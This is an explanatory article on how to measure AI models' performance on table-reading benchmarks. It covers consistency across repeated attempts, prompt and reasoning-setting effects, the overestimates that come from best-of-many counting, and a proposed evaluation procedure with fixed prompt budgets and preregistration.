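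Kelly and colleagues argue that a missing capability is rarely the cause, because the top models solved almost every set at least once in 16 attempts. That is a low standard, which Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite met on 98.8% of the sets even though it was fully consistent on only 18.6%. If having a capability means succeeding reliably, that model lacks many of these capabilities. A model that solves three variants every time and fails the fourth every time probably has a narrower ability than the task's name suggests.

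The 86% comes from an exam that isn't a sample of everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single attempt, which is below the best models, but nobody measured how consistent people are. None of the categories covers tables in text form. Models were more consistent on text than on images, and the top nine scored 83% to 97% on text-only sets, so their consistency on text tables may be higher than the overall figure.

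Consistency also depends on elicitation. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% at its highest reasoning setting and 74.3% at a low one. A user who doesn't know about the setting may run the model at the low one after reading reviews of how it performs at the highest.

Which score matters depends on who will use the model. A water company that sends 10,000 pump records through the same software can tune its prompt once, so a tuned score is a fair estimate of the performance it will get. For people who paste in whatever table they have, an average score over ordinary prompts is a better estimate.

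### A bound that requires the right answers

Researchers can also overestimate models' capability. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, ran 21 models ten times each on the questions in 16 benchmarks, most of them for coding. For their most generous estimate, they counted a question as solved if any of the 210 attempts was right. By that count, average accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 82.4% for the best single model on each benchmark.

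The paper's subtitle is "Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance", but the 82% is a reduction in errors. It is the average of the reductions on the 16 benchmarks. Calculated from the average accuracies instead, the reduction is 73%:

```
errors, best single model:   100 − 82.4 = 17.6%
errors, best of 210:         100 − 95.2 =  4.8%
reduction:                   (17.6 − 4.8) / 17.6 = 73%
```

Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that both figures assume a judge that always recognises the right answer and costs nothing. Even with a free judge, the attempts cost on average about 55 times as much as using the best single model. On GPQA Diamond, one attempt from each of the 21 models was enough for a score of 100%, but each question has four options, so 21 random guesses would include the right answer 99.8% of the time.

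Fowler and colleagues' other main estimate is more careful. It assigns each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, and corrects for models that look best only through luck. This gives 88.8%, slightly below the uncorrected 89.4%. Achieving 88.8% in practice would still require knowing which model is best for each question, which they estimated from marked answers. Both estimates combine 21 models, so neither measures what any single model can do.

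Fowler and colleagues call these gains "achievable today", which may be true where answers are easy to check. A programmer can run several candidate programs against tests and keep one that passes, and an accountant can compare a total with the ledger. But checking a lookup usually means doing it again, and nobody can check a prediction about the West pump until the year is over. When Zhang and colleagues chose among table formats by voting, without knowing the answers, they achieved only about a third of the apparent possible improvement.

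### A procedure for a table benchmark

A benchmark can serve both kinds of reader if it reports a tuned score together with the results of ordinary prompts. NAAIMES (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, includes elicitation experiments in its guidance for outside evaluators, alongside the design of the test itself. For a table benchmark with 700 questions, the work could go like this:

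1. Set aside 200 questions for development and keep 500 for the test. Divide them by table, so that no table appears in both parts, and include some newly made tables whose answers can't have leaked.
2. Fix the budget before running anything. Every model gets the same twelve prompt configurations, for instance four formats, each with no examples, with two examples, and with two examples plus a request to reason first. Limits on output length, reasoning and tools are part of the budget.
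3. Run all twelve on the development questions, read a sample of the answers marked wrong, and repair the marking rule if necessary. Then choose the best configuration for each model and write the choice down.
4. Run all twelve on the test questions. Report the average, the spread and the score of the configuration chosen in advance.

This takes 8,400 answers per model (12 × 700). The results for two invented models might look like this:

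| Result on the test questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of twelve configurations | 71% | 74% |
| Lowest and highest | 48% and 83% | 71% and 77% |
| Configuration chosen in advance | 82% | 75% |
| Questions right in all twelve | 39% | 62% |

Model A is the better choice for a company that controls its own prompts, while model B is safer for people who paste in their own tables. A benchmark that used a single format could have ranked either model first, depending on the format. The 83% shouldn't be the headline figure, because selecting it requires the test answers.

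When comparing models, it's important to try the same number of prompts on each. If a developer tries 200 prompts on its own model and one on a competitor's, part of any lead its model has comes from the extra attempts. The prompts can differ between models, since the best format for one may be a poor choice for another.

If the chosen configuration scores 20%, the evaluator can report that the model scored 20% with the best of twelve prompts and no tools. Concluding that the model can't do the task requires more testing. The evaluator could keep adding configurations until the score on new questions stops rising, and give the model smaller tables in the same format to confirm that it understands the request. The evaluator could also fine-tune an open-weight model on a few good solutions. If the score stays low after these tests, that is fairly strong evidence of a limit in the model's capability,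 though an untried prompt could still raise the score.

Evaluators can make the result more credible by publicly registering the plan before the test. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for this. For the final report, Gringras and Salahshoor offer VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist that covers details such as the model version, the date and the reasoning setting.

For tables, the report should also include the complete text of every prompt, with one table exactly as the model received it, because "JSON" alone could mean a table written by rows or by columns. Publishing the raw outputs as well lets anyone who distrusts the scoring rule apply a different one without rerunning the models.
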